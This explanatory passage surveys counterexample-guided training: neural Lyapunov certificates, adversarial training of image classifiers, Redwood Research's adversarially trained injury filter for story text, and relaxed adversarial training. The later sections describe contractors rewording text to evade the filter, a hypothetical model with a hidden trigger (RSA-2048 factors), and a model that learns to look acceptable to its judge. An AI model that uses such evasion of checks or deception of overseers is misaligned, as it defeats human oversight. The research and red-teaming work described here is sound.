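The training states need no labels, because the equations of motion determine whether V is falling at each one. To keep the learner from overfitting to single counterexamples, Abate and colleagues added 20 random states near each one. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), which covers vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids, uses 20 noisy copies of each counterexample for the same purpose.

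Training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. At radius 500, a network with 50 hidden neurons succeeded in 12 seconds, while the one with two neurons ran out of time. Two neurons are enough to express x² + 62,500y², which works at that radius, so the difficulty in this case must lie in the training. Abate and colleagues suggest instead that a small network may lack the flexibility for a large region. Networks with two hidden layers did worse, and none finished at radius 200 or above.

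Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, had already used a similar loop to learn the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Their learner lowers this loss over N sampled states:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,-V(x_i)\bigr)+\max\bigl(0,\tfrac{dV}{dt}(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]+V(0)^2$$

A state adds to the loss only if the candidate Lyapunov function V is negative there or rises as the system moves from it. Training starts from a standard linear controller that works near the resting point, because starting from random values rarely produces a good controller. The solver dReal, which can handle sines and other non-polynomial functions, searches for counterexamples.

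| System | State variables | Sampled states | Training time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 500 | 25.5 s | 0.6 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 500 | 36.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 1,000 | 1,455 s | 51 s |
| Balancing two-link robot | 4 | 1,000 | 6,000 s | 458 s |

When Abate and colleagues ran this method on four polynomial systems, it succeeded within a radius of 1 and timed out at larger radii, while their method reached radii of 100 to 1,000. The comparison favors their method, though, which handles only polynomial equations, for which Z3 gives exact answers, and doesn't have to learn a controller.

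### What the proof covers

The solver checks only a bounded region, so its proof doesn't cover what happens if a path leaves that region. For example, the function V = x² + 2,500y² is falling at every state in the disc of radius 100 except the centre. But a path that starts at (50, 50) leaves the disc almost at once, and x climbs to about 2 × 10²¹ before the path comes back. V falls while the path is inside the disc because the fall in y outweighs the rise in x.

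To guarantee a return to rest, engineers choose a level set (the states where V is below some value) that fits entirely inside the region. A path can't leave this set unless V rises, and the set is called a certified region of attraction. Here the largest such set is an ellipse that runs from −100 to 100 in x but only from −2 to 2 in y. On the pendulum, Chang and colleagues obtained a certified region of attraction about three times as large as the linear controller's.

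The proof also covers only the equations, not the physical machine. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the equations are learned from measurements, so a proof that is correct for the learned model can fail to hold for the real system if the model has errors. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem easier to check but adds another approximation between the proof and the drone. One remedy is to prove that V decreases despite any disturbance up to a stated size, which helps if the real errors stay below that size.

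dReal's numerical tolerance can produce false counterexamples, but it never makes the loop accept a wrong function. When dReal reports that no violation exists, none does. When it returns a violation, that state may only break a slightly stricter version of the condition. Suppose V falls everywhere, but at one state only at a rate of 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01, dReal may return that state as a counterexample, and the learner then trains on a state it didn't need. For the ducted fan and the two-link robot, however, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions themselves to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so those two proofs are a little weaker.

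Many proofs also leave out a small area around the resting point, because dV/dt is 0 there and a verifier can't show that it is negative. For example, suppose a verifier splits the region into boxes and calculates a range for dV/dt on each. If V = x² and dx/dt = −x, then dV/dt = −2x². On the box from 0.5 to 1, dV/dt is at most −0.5, so the box passes. On the box from 0 to 0.5 it can be as high as 0, so the verifier halves the box. The half from 0.25 to 0.5 passes, but the half that touches 0 doesn't, and the same happens after every further split. If the verifier may ignore everything below 0.001, ten halvings are enough.

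With this gap, the proof shows that paths reach a small area around the resting point and stay there, but not that they settle at the point. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states its result in this form for continuous-time systems. The difference is usually too small to matter physically, but it can hide a mistake. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which a language model proposes certificates for a solver or the proof checker Lean to verify, revisits a two-variable problem from 2022 whose original proof left out a disc of radius 0.1 around the target. The original controller did not hold the system still at the target, but the proof was valid because it made no claim about that disc. *LLM2Cert* adds the requirement that the controller hold the system still there, and certifies the full disc of radius 0.8.

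### Checking one flat piece at a time

Li and colleagues describe the most widely used approach to larger problems, which uses the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN. The verifier first runs a quick gradient search for a violation. It then calculates a linear bound on each box, which is usually tighter than a plain range, and a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once.

This is difficult because V and the equations of motion are both nonlinear, and errors in bounding one add to errors in bounding the other. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) avoids this by using ReLU networks. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the verifier lists every piece. The lowest value of V on each piece is at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so only the equations of motion still need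 bounding. This also lets the verifier reduce the excluded area to a radius of 0.000001, compared with between 0.0001 and 0.1 for three rival tools.

These are some of the results for the complete loop, including training:

| System | State variables | Certificate network | Flat pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz equations | 3 | 2 layers of 24 | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Two-link arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3 layers of 14 | 3,010 | 3,194 s |
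| Epidemic in 6 linked populations | 6 | 3 layers of 8 | 256 | 8.3 s |
| Epidemic in 10 linked populations | 10 | 3 layers of 8 | 107 | 77 s |

Fossil, an earlier tool that also uses a counterexample-guided loop, was faster on the epidemics with three and four populations but did not finish within the one-hour limit on those with eight or more. Yarbrough and colleagues also report certifying larger regions than two other methods, but the regions are not directly comparable. The other two methods certify regions of attraction, while Yarbrough and colleagues' conditions hold throughout a chosen box that paths may leave, as with the disc of radius 100.

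The verifier returns a counterexample from every piece that fails. For an early candidate on the Lorenz equations, it found 221 in 12 seconds, showing the learner many more of its errors than a single counterexample would. Its advantage over other verifiers was greatest near the end of training. One late candidate for the robot arm failed on only one piece out of thousands. Yarbrough and colleagues' verifier found the violation in 13 seconds, while alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck, another leading verifier, had not found it after an hour.

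A quick search can miss such rare failures, so it can't replace the final check. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) describes a first training stage that uses only gradient search, to avoid the computation a solver requires. The stage ends when fewer than 1% of the states it tries are violations and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing. This stage alone doesn't prove that the controller is stable. The loop in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses gradient search for the inner rounds and then calls dReal.

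### What limits the size

The certificate networks in the table have 24 to 48 neurons. Yarbrough and colleagues also listed the pieces of much larger networks, without proving anything about stability. One network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons had 6.4 million pieces, and listing them took 16 minutes on a 64-core processor.

For a random network with m neurons and p inputs, the expected number of pieces grows roughly as

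$$\frac{m^p}{p!}$$

so doubling the neurons multiplies it by 4 for two state variables and by 1,024 for ten. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 17 million pieces for the ten-population epidemic, where the trained network had 107. That certificate was evidently very simple, so the result is weak evidence about ten-variable systems in general. The four-variable robot arm took about 41 times as long.

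Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that even checking whether V is positive is co-NP-complete. A violating state is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all violations in every case. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a faster box-splitting verifier but still calls very large systems "a fundamental challenge" because the computation required rises rapidly with the number of state variables. For systems with random noise, the method in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) goes only up to five state variables.

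Handling ten variables isn't new, either. Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate (2020) did it in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*, using polynomials of a fixed form instead of networks. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) may have the more impressive recent result. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, they trained a controller for a drone model with ten state variables and certified a ten-dimensional region in under ten minutes. They used a different certificate, which proves that neighbouring paths move closer together.

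A simple grid would need far more points than the 1,000 sampled states Chang and colleagues trained on for the six-variable fan. With only 21 values per variable, it would have about 86 million. The comparison is uneven because their solver covers everything between the samples. But a grid leaves gaps too, and closing them requires a limit on how fast the conditions can change between points. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid the grid by calculating bounds for a whole box at once and checking 2ⁿ corner cases for n state variables, or 1,024 for the drone.

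Li and colleagues think the loop is part of the problem. It often needs a carefully chosen starting point, and it can produce a network that is correct but hard to verify, since training on single states does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. Their alternative, certified training, divides the region into boxes and trains the network on the verifier's bound for each one. If training can't bring a box's bound to the required side of zero, the method splits the box and continues. Counterexamples can still contribute to the loss. On a drone that moves in a vertical plane, this produced a model five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

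## Image classifiers trained on perturbed pictures

The certificate networks in the last section had at most a dozen or so inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the networks that classify such pictures have millions of weights. The methods in Wong (2020), *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks*, can prove robustness only for networks up to medium size. Most work on image classifiers therefore uses a gradient search, which can find failures but can't rule them out.

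Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this kind of adversarial training its standard form. They look for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and δ is a change to the picture that alters no pixel value by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part finds the weights with the lowest average loss under those changes. The implied specification is that every picture within ε of a labelled picture has the same label. The limit applies to each picture separately, whereas the distributionally robust version shares one budget across all the data.

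### Projected gradient descent

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst change. Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, their training works like this:

```
for each batch of training pictures x with labels y:
    x' = x + a random change of at most 8 per value
    repeat 7 times:
        x' = x' + 2 * sign(gradient of the loss at x')
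        clip x' so that every value is within 8 of x
    adjust the weights to lower the loss at x'
```

For each number in the picture, the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss. For example, a value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start is 125 and a higher value increases the loss, the first step takes it to 127. The second step would take it to 129, so clipping (the "projection") brings it back to 128. The adversary moves all 3,072 values at once and then recalculates the gradient, because the best direction for one value can change when the others have moved.

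CEGIS keeps every counterexample, and its learner has to satisfy all of them. PGD training uses each attacked picture to adjust the weights once, then discards it. When the same training picture comes up again, the adversary starts from a new random point and attacks the current weights. The learner only lowers the average loss, so it may get many attacked pictures wrong, including ones it got right earlier. Training stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, even if the adversary can still find failures.

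There is some evidence that the search works well. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several test pictures. The searches ended at different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on pictures perturbed by a seven-step attack classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under an attack of one large step, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

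### Errors that rise late in training

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network that fitted almost all the attacked training pictures. Its accuracy on attacked test pictures was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training pictures.

Two years later, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer training makes the test result worse. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, and cut the size of the weight adjustments tenfold after 100 and again after 150. Shortly after the first cut, the error on attacked test pictures reached a low of 43.2%. By the end it had risen to 51.4%, even though the error on attacked training pictures had kept falling. The same thing happened on three other sets of pictures:

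| Pictures | Attacked test error, lowest | Attacked test error, end | Ordinary test error, at the lowest point | Ordinary test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first three rows, error on ordinary pictures fell slightly while error on attacked pictures rose, so someone checking only the ordinary test pictures would have seen nothing wrong. The ImageNet result is less clear. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had published, its error fluctuated a lot, and it also got worse on ordinary pictures.

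Stopping training at the right moment reduced error on attacked images as much as several years of new methods had. TRADES, a 2019 method whose loss explicitly balances error on ordinary images against error on attacked ones, had a reported error of 43.4% on attacked images, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Plain PGD training reached 42.3% at its best point with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its error on attacked images rose to 50.6%.

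Choosing the stopping point by looking at the test pictures would be cheating, so they also tried holding back 1,000 training pictures and stopping when performance on those was best. They compared this with the usual remedies for overfitting, using a smaller network:

| Method | Attacked test error, lowest | Attacked test error, end |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, using held-back pictures | 46.7% | 46.9% |
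| L1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Squared penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking out a square of each picture) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of pictures and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(For early stopping, the last column gives the error at the chosen stopping point. For the squared penalty, another table in the paper gives a final error of 51.4%, but only 55.2% matches the increase printed beside it.)

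When training ran to the end, none of the remedies beat early stopping. Penalties strong enough to remove the overfitting also made the network worse on both training and test pictures, and weaker ones did not remove it. Combining a remedy with early stopping helped very little, except when the remedy was the extra pictures. With those, the test error no longer rose steadily, but it varied by almost ten points from one pass to another, so choosing a good moment to stop still mattered.

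Doubling the width of the larger network lowered its best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so using a smaller network was not the solution either. Mądry and colleagues had found that very small networks trained against PGD could give every picture the same label, although they learned to classify pictures well without an adversary. Resisting attacks requires a more complicated boundary between classes, so preferring simple models makes it harder.

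### Too few pictures to search around

The adversary changes each value in a training picture by at most 8, so it searches only a small region around each of the 50,000 pictures. A new photograph almost certainly lies outside all of these regions, unless it is a near-duplicate of a training picture. The network can therefore learn to resist attacks around each training picture separately, much as a program can handle −5 with a special case. Fresh random starts don't prevent this, because they only change where the search begins within the same region.

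Schmidt and colleagues use a simple model to show why resisting attacks may take more data. Each picture is a list of d numbers, and the two classes are clouds around opposite points, μ and −μ, whose coordinates are about 1 in size. Each coordinate of a picture also has random noise of about d^(1/4). A linear classifier can use one labelled picture as its weights, with the signs reversed if the picture comes from the second class. Ignoring constants, its margin on a new picture is about d, which is enough for 99% accuracy. The margin is this large because the useful part adds up across coordinates while the noise largely cancels.

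Under attack, the margin of a linear classifier falls by ε times the L1 norm of its weights. These weights contain all the noise of the one picture, so the loss of margin is about ε · d · d^(1/4), which is larger than d when there are enough coordinates. Averaging n pictures divides the noise by √n. The classifier then holds out if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,d^{5/4}}{\sqrt n}\lesssim d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\gtrsim\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

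One picture is enough for ordinary accuracy at any d, but the number needed for robustness grows with √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can do much better in this model.

The model accounts for a gap between training and test pictures, but not for an error that rises late in training. Two recent papers attribute the rise to memorisation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looked at test pictures that resisted attack at the best point in training but not at the end. It reports that the final network still classified these pictures correctly when nobody attacked them, so it had kept the useful features and lost only its safety margin. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes that the network memorises details of hard training pictures, which help it resist attacks on those pictures but not on new ones. To test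 this, the researchers gave some training pictures wrong labels, which reduced robustness to attack when the pictures were normal but made little difference when they were hard. This fits the proposal, since it suggests that little of what the network learned from hard pictures carried over to new ones.

### Generated pictures and the current record

If the problem is a shortage of pictures, adding generated ones should help. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures, using most of the pictures only once per network. Larger networks, more pictures and more realistic pictures all improved robustness. They used these results to choose the settings for a network trained on 300 million different generated pictures, mixed with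 the real ones. It classified 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. A network trained without real pictures reached 71.7% on attacked ones.

More compute explains part of the gain, but earlier work had also used its compute inefficiently. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder scored about one point higher with the same amount of compute, because it trained on more pictures.

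These scores come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. This is a much harder test than PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network scored 51.3% against a 50-step PGD attack and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

In April 2026, 73.71% was still the best score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network with that score first. The best CIFAR-100 score on RobustBench was 42.66%, from a network published in 2023.

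AutoAttack combines four attacks but can still overstate a network's robustness. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Adding it to the record-holding network raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%. An attack designed to get usable gradients through the new operation lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

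Bartoldson and colleagues predict that scores will level off near 90%, however much data and computing power researchers use. They estimate that reaching 90% with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. To find out why scores might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled the best network. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly matched its label. For example, an attacked picture of a horse might look like a deer. If people classified every valid attacked picture correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%.

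The match with the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but it depends on three judges and a long extrapolation. The invalid pictures are a more solid finding. They show that the specification is sometimes wrong even at a limit of 8, because it requires the old label for a picture that now shows something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

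The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD classified 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, while the same design trained normally got 95.2%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 robust networks from the leaderboard. Where there was an ordinary network of exactly the same design to compare, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The average loss on CIFAR-10 was 4.0 points when the limit was instead on the Euclidean length of the change. Only two of the robust networks did better than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

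Bunzel also reports larger gaps, up to 29.5 points on average, between the robust networks and the best ordinary network of any design. Those gaps partly reflect better designs and more training data, so the same-design comparison is fairer. Even that comparison may understate how much robust training lowers accuracy, because many robust networks trained on millions of extra pictures that the ordinary ones lacked.

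Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The usual argument that it is relies on features that are useful but easily altered. Suppose a classifier has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time, and 100 weak features, each averaging 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier should use it. But an adversary that can move each feature by 0.6 can turn an average of 0.3 into −0.3, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, so it is right only 95% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the task itself. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* argues that neural networks face a similar trade-off, because an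 attacker can exploit the same sensitivity that separates the classes.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on attacked ones have risen together. Between 2017 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 results rose from 87.3% to 93.68% on ordinary pictures and from 45.8% to 73.71% on attacked ones, even though the later attacks were tougher. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains in both when a network also learns from the internal features of an image generator. These results show that much of the early loss in ordinary accuracy came from too little data and poor training, but not that the remaining loss will disappear. The invalid pictures, which were changed enough to resemble another class, suggest that some loss will remain at the current perturbation limit, since a network that must call a deer-like picture a horse may have to get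 some real deer wrong.

### Attacks left out of training

PGD training can also overfit to the adversary. This is clearest when PGD is replaced with a single step of size ε, which requires much less computation. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained this way with the usual limit of 8 classified 84.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, but 0% under AutoAttack. With a limit of 4, the same method got 61.6% right under attack.

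Part of the reason, according to Wong, is that a single step from the original picture changes every value by the full ε or not at all, so training includes no changes of intermediate size. Starting the step from a random point largely solves this. With that change and some general speed-ups, Wong trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under a PGD attack in about six minutes, compared with 17 minutes for seven-step training with the same speed-ups. Apparently, an adversary used in training can be quite weak if its examples are varied enough. But when Rice and colleagues trained for longer with the recommended step size, the network collapsed again, and they had to use smaller steps.

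This collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, is different from the slower rise in test error. A stronger attack on the training pictures reveals the collapse at once, but the slower rise happens under the same attack used in training and shows up only on new pictures.

More steps or random starts don't help against a kind of change that the training never included. A limit of 8 on every value rules out large changes to a few values. An adversary with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 (with values scaled from 0 to 1) can change a single value by half the full range, about 16 times as far as the limit of 8 allows. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel also exceeds that limit wherever neighbouring pixels differ by more than 8, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

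Training against one kind of change gives some protection against others. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a limit on how much each pixel could change, and it also resisted fairly large changes measured by Euclidean length. However, its accuracy dropped sharply when changes to individual pixels slightly exceeded the training limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard against several kinds of limit and found that worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average. Wong notes from earlier work that training against one kind of change can even make a network more vulnerable to another. Wong's remedy was to train against three kinds of limit at once, which worked better than simply combining the existing attacks.

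## A text filter trained to miss no injuries

Adversarial training for image classifiers looks for failures only in a small region around each training picture. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested training an adversary to search for catastrophic failures with no limit on which inputs it may try, then training the system on whatever the adversary finds. A powerful AI system could quickly do irreversible damage, so it must never fail too badly, even in rare or unfamiliar situations, and good average performance on the training data doesn't ensure that.

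### Rare failures and long searches

A formula from Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) shows how little a clean test record guarantees. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all of n tests and then runs m times in use, on inputs from the same source. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

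To see why, let p be the chance that the model behaves acceptably on one input. It passes all n tests with probability pⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The average probability that it passes the tests and then gets through m uses without a failure is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance of no failure in use, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula. After 100,000 clean tests, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 1,000 uses and 99.9% over the next 100 million.

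Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, from malign failures, in which it remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case, although they can be very dangerous when the stakes are high. Malign failures seemed to him less likely, and perhaps entirely avoidable. That hope depended on a judge much smarter than the system, such as a person with a lot of AI assistance, who could recognise a malign failure when shown one.

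He also raised the main objection himself, which is that the adversary will probably miss some failures however hard it searches. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 16th then takes 18 hours, and the 35th takes more than a thousand years. If ordinary use turned up failures at the same rate, a million copies of the system would reach the 35th in less than ten hours. The world is also far more complicated than any training procedure, so it will produce some kinds of failure that the adversary can't.

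Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that an adversary with enough information might plausibly find every way the system could fail, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. Heuristic adversaries usually have this problem. Verification would show whether any failures remained, but it needs a specification, and Shah doubted that anyone could write one for what we want from a powerful AI system.

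### Stories without injuries

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on fiction in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that someone is injured in the new sentence, and a filter blocks the sentence if that probability is too high. The classifier was the learner, and a counterexample was an injury that it let through.

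People used a written definition to judge what counted as an injury. The new sentence had to introduce an injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death. The adversaries could write any story, even one the story-writing model would probably never produce.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, each a three-sentence prompt with a continuation. About 10% were injurious. Three rounds of attacks followed:

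| Round | Adversary | Snippets added to training | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 rewording snippets from round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, a contractor could submit a snippet if it seemed injurious and the classifier gave it a score below 5%. In the second, the team kept only rewordings that got past the classifier. For the third, the team built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking a word listed plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, removing enough ordinary snippets to keep the total at 166,210.

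The table shows that human labelling was a weak point. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed injurious, but labellers agreed with them about fewer than half of the handwritten ones. In the final tests, two labellers given the same snippet disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary ones and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Searching for the classifier's mistakes also turns up cases on which people disagree.

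Ziegler and colleagues made the filter very cautious, blocking any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. This also blocked around a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the quality of the stories hardly fell. When contractors compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

On ordinary text, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The test set had 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two of these before the attacks and two after all three rounds. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that 0.003% of filtered continuations contained an injury at the start and 0.002% at the end, but with so few misses, this difference could easily be chance. Without a filter, the share was about 2.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from the original classifier and the strict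 threshold.

At a rate of 0.003%, someone reading random continuations would get through about 33,000 of them for each injury. A contractor trying to fool the same classifier needed only minutes. These are the average times to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
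| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

So the attacks took about twice as long after training, with or without the tool. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final version usually worked on the earlier ones too, so retraining had apparently fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

But a doubling is still far from the goal of no failures. Even if each further project of this size doubled the time again, which seems optimistic, going from 13 minutes to about 220 hours would take ten doublings.

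### A more critical assessment

After the paper first came out, its lead author, Daniel Ziegler, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022) that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced failures on random text, and the classifier still missed blatant injuries. A colleague spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to produce a continuation that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and ends in a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, so it passed the filter.

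Ziegler found that the classifier, unlike a CEGIS learner, didn't fit its counterexamples. Labellers had judged 67% of the third-round snippets held back for validation injurious, but the classifier rated more than 99% of the snippets as probably harmless. With 304 million parameters, the model was probably too small to learn much from a few thousand difficult examples.

The team had told contractors attacking the classifier to push its score as low as possible while still including an injury, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases. Typically, a character hints that someone else slit a throat the day before. Training on these cases gave the classifier little practice with explicit injuries such as exploding eyes.

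Many contractors also found a simple trick and kept using it. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the third round. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the attacks, which is overfitting to the adversary. The doubled attack times can't rule this out, because contractors used the same methods in the test as in training. With more frequent retraining, recognisable attacks would soon have stopped working, and the contractors would have had to write snippets that looked like ordinary text.

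Larger models might have done better. In a comment on Ziegler's article, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 missed the exploding eyes when asked directly but detected them when prompted to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model. The relevant test would be how easily someone could break GPT-3 with the same tools.

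Most of the filter's failures were benign in Christiano's sense, because a classifier that misses an injury has usually just misunderstood the sentence. The experiment therefore tested a kind of reliability that Christiano had thought impossible to guarantee, and it provides little evidence about malign failures. Ziegler proposed changing the task so that failing would take skill. If the model wrote the stories itself and only vivid descriptions of injuries counted as failures, a model too weak to write such descriptions would almost never fail, and one capable of writing them should also be capable of learning not to. Ziegler also didn't consider the project a fair test of adversarial training in general, because the team had made too many avoidable mistakes.

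### Describing a failure instead of producing it

An adversary that has to supply an actual input cannot expose every failure. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had factored the number when he proposed the example, so no adversary could have written the input that triggers the failure. But someone might publish the factors once the model is in use, and the model could check them with a single multiplication.

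In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. A judge then has to work out whether the model would behave unacceptably, without being able to run it on a real example. "Unacceptable" is meant to cover malign failures but not honest mistakes.

Christiano set two conditions for this to work. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if the model fails on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet. If the adversary may submit "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", it can find a failure easily, but no model can pass, because the failure is part of the description. If the adversary may submit only complete inputs, the test is fair, but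 the adversary again can't find the factors.

Hubinger's solution is to allow almost any description and weight it by how likely it is to come up:

$$\text{penalty}=P(\text{an input in use fits the description})\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour, given that it fits})$$

If one input in 10,000 fits a description and the model behaves unacceptably on 20% of those inputs, the penalty is 0.00002. The unfair description no longer counts against a safe model, because hardly any inputs would fit it. If the probabilities are accurate, the penalty is never larger than the model's overall chance of behaving unacceptably on an input, since a description can cover at most all of the failures.

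Getting accurate probabilities is the hard part. Hubinger wants them to come from an "amplified" version of the model, one with extra help such as people working alongside it, which would also act as the adversary. This version would need good tools for understanding the original model's internal workings, because it can't try out the factors and observe the results.

Training against this judge creates another way to overfit. The model may learn to look acceptable to the judge, which makes any remaining bad behaviour harder to detect. When a reader raised this, Hubinger agreed that it was one of the main concerns but thought it was ordinary overfitting and could be solved. He argued that the judge has to work only until the model becomes deceptive, so training could aim to prevent deception from arising. This seems optimistic, since a model that is already deceptive could produce the same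 clean record as one that never becomes deceptive.

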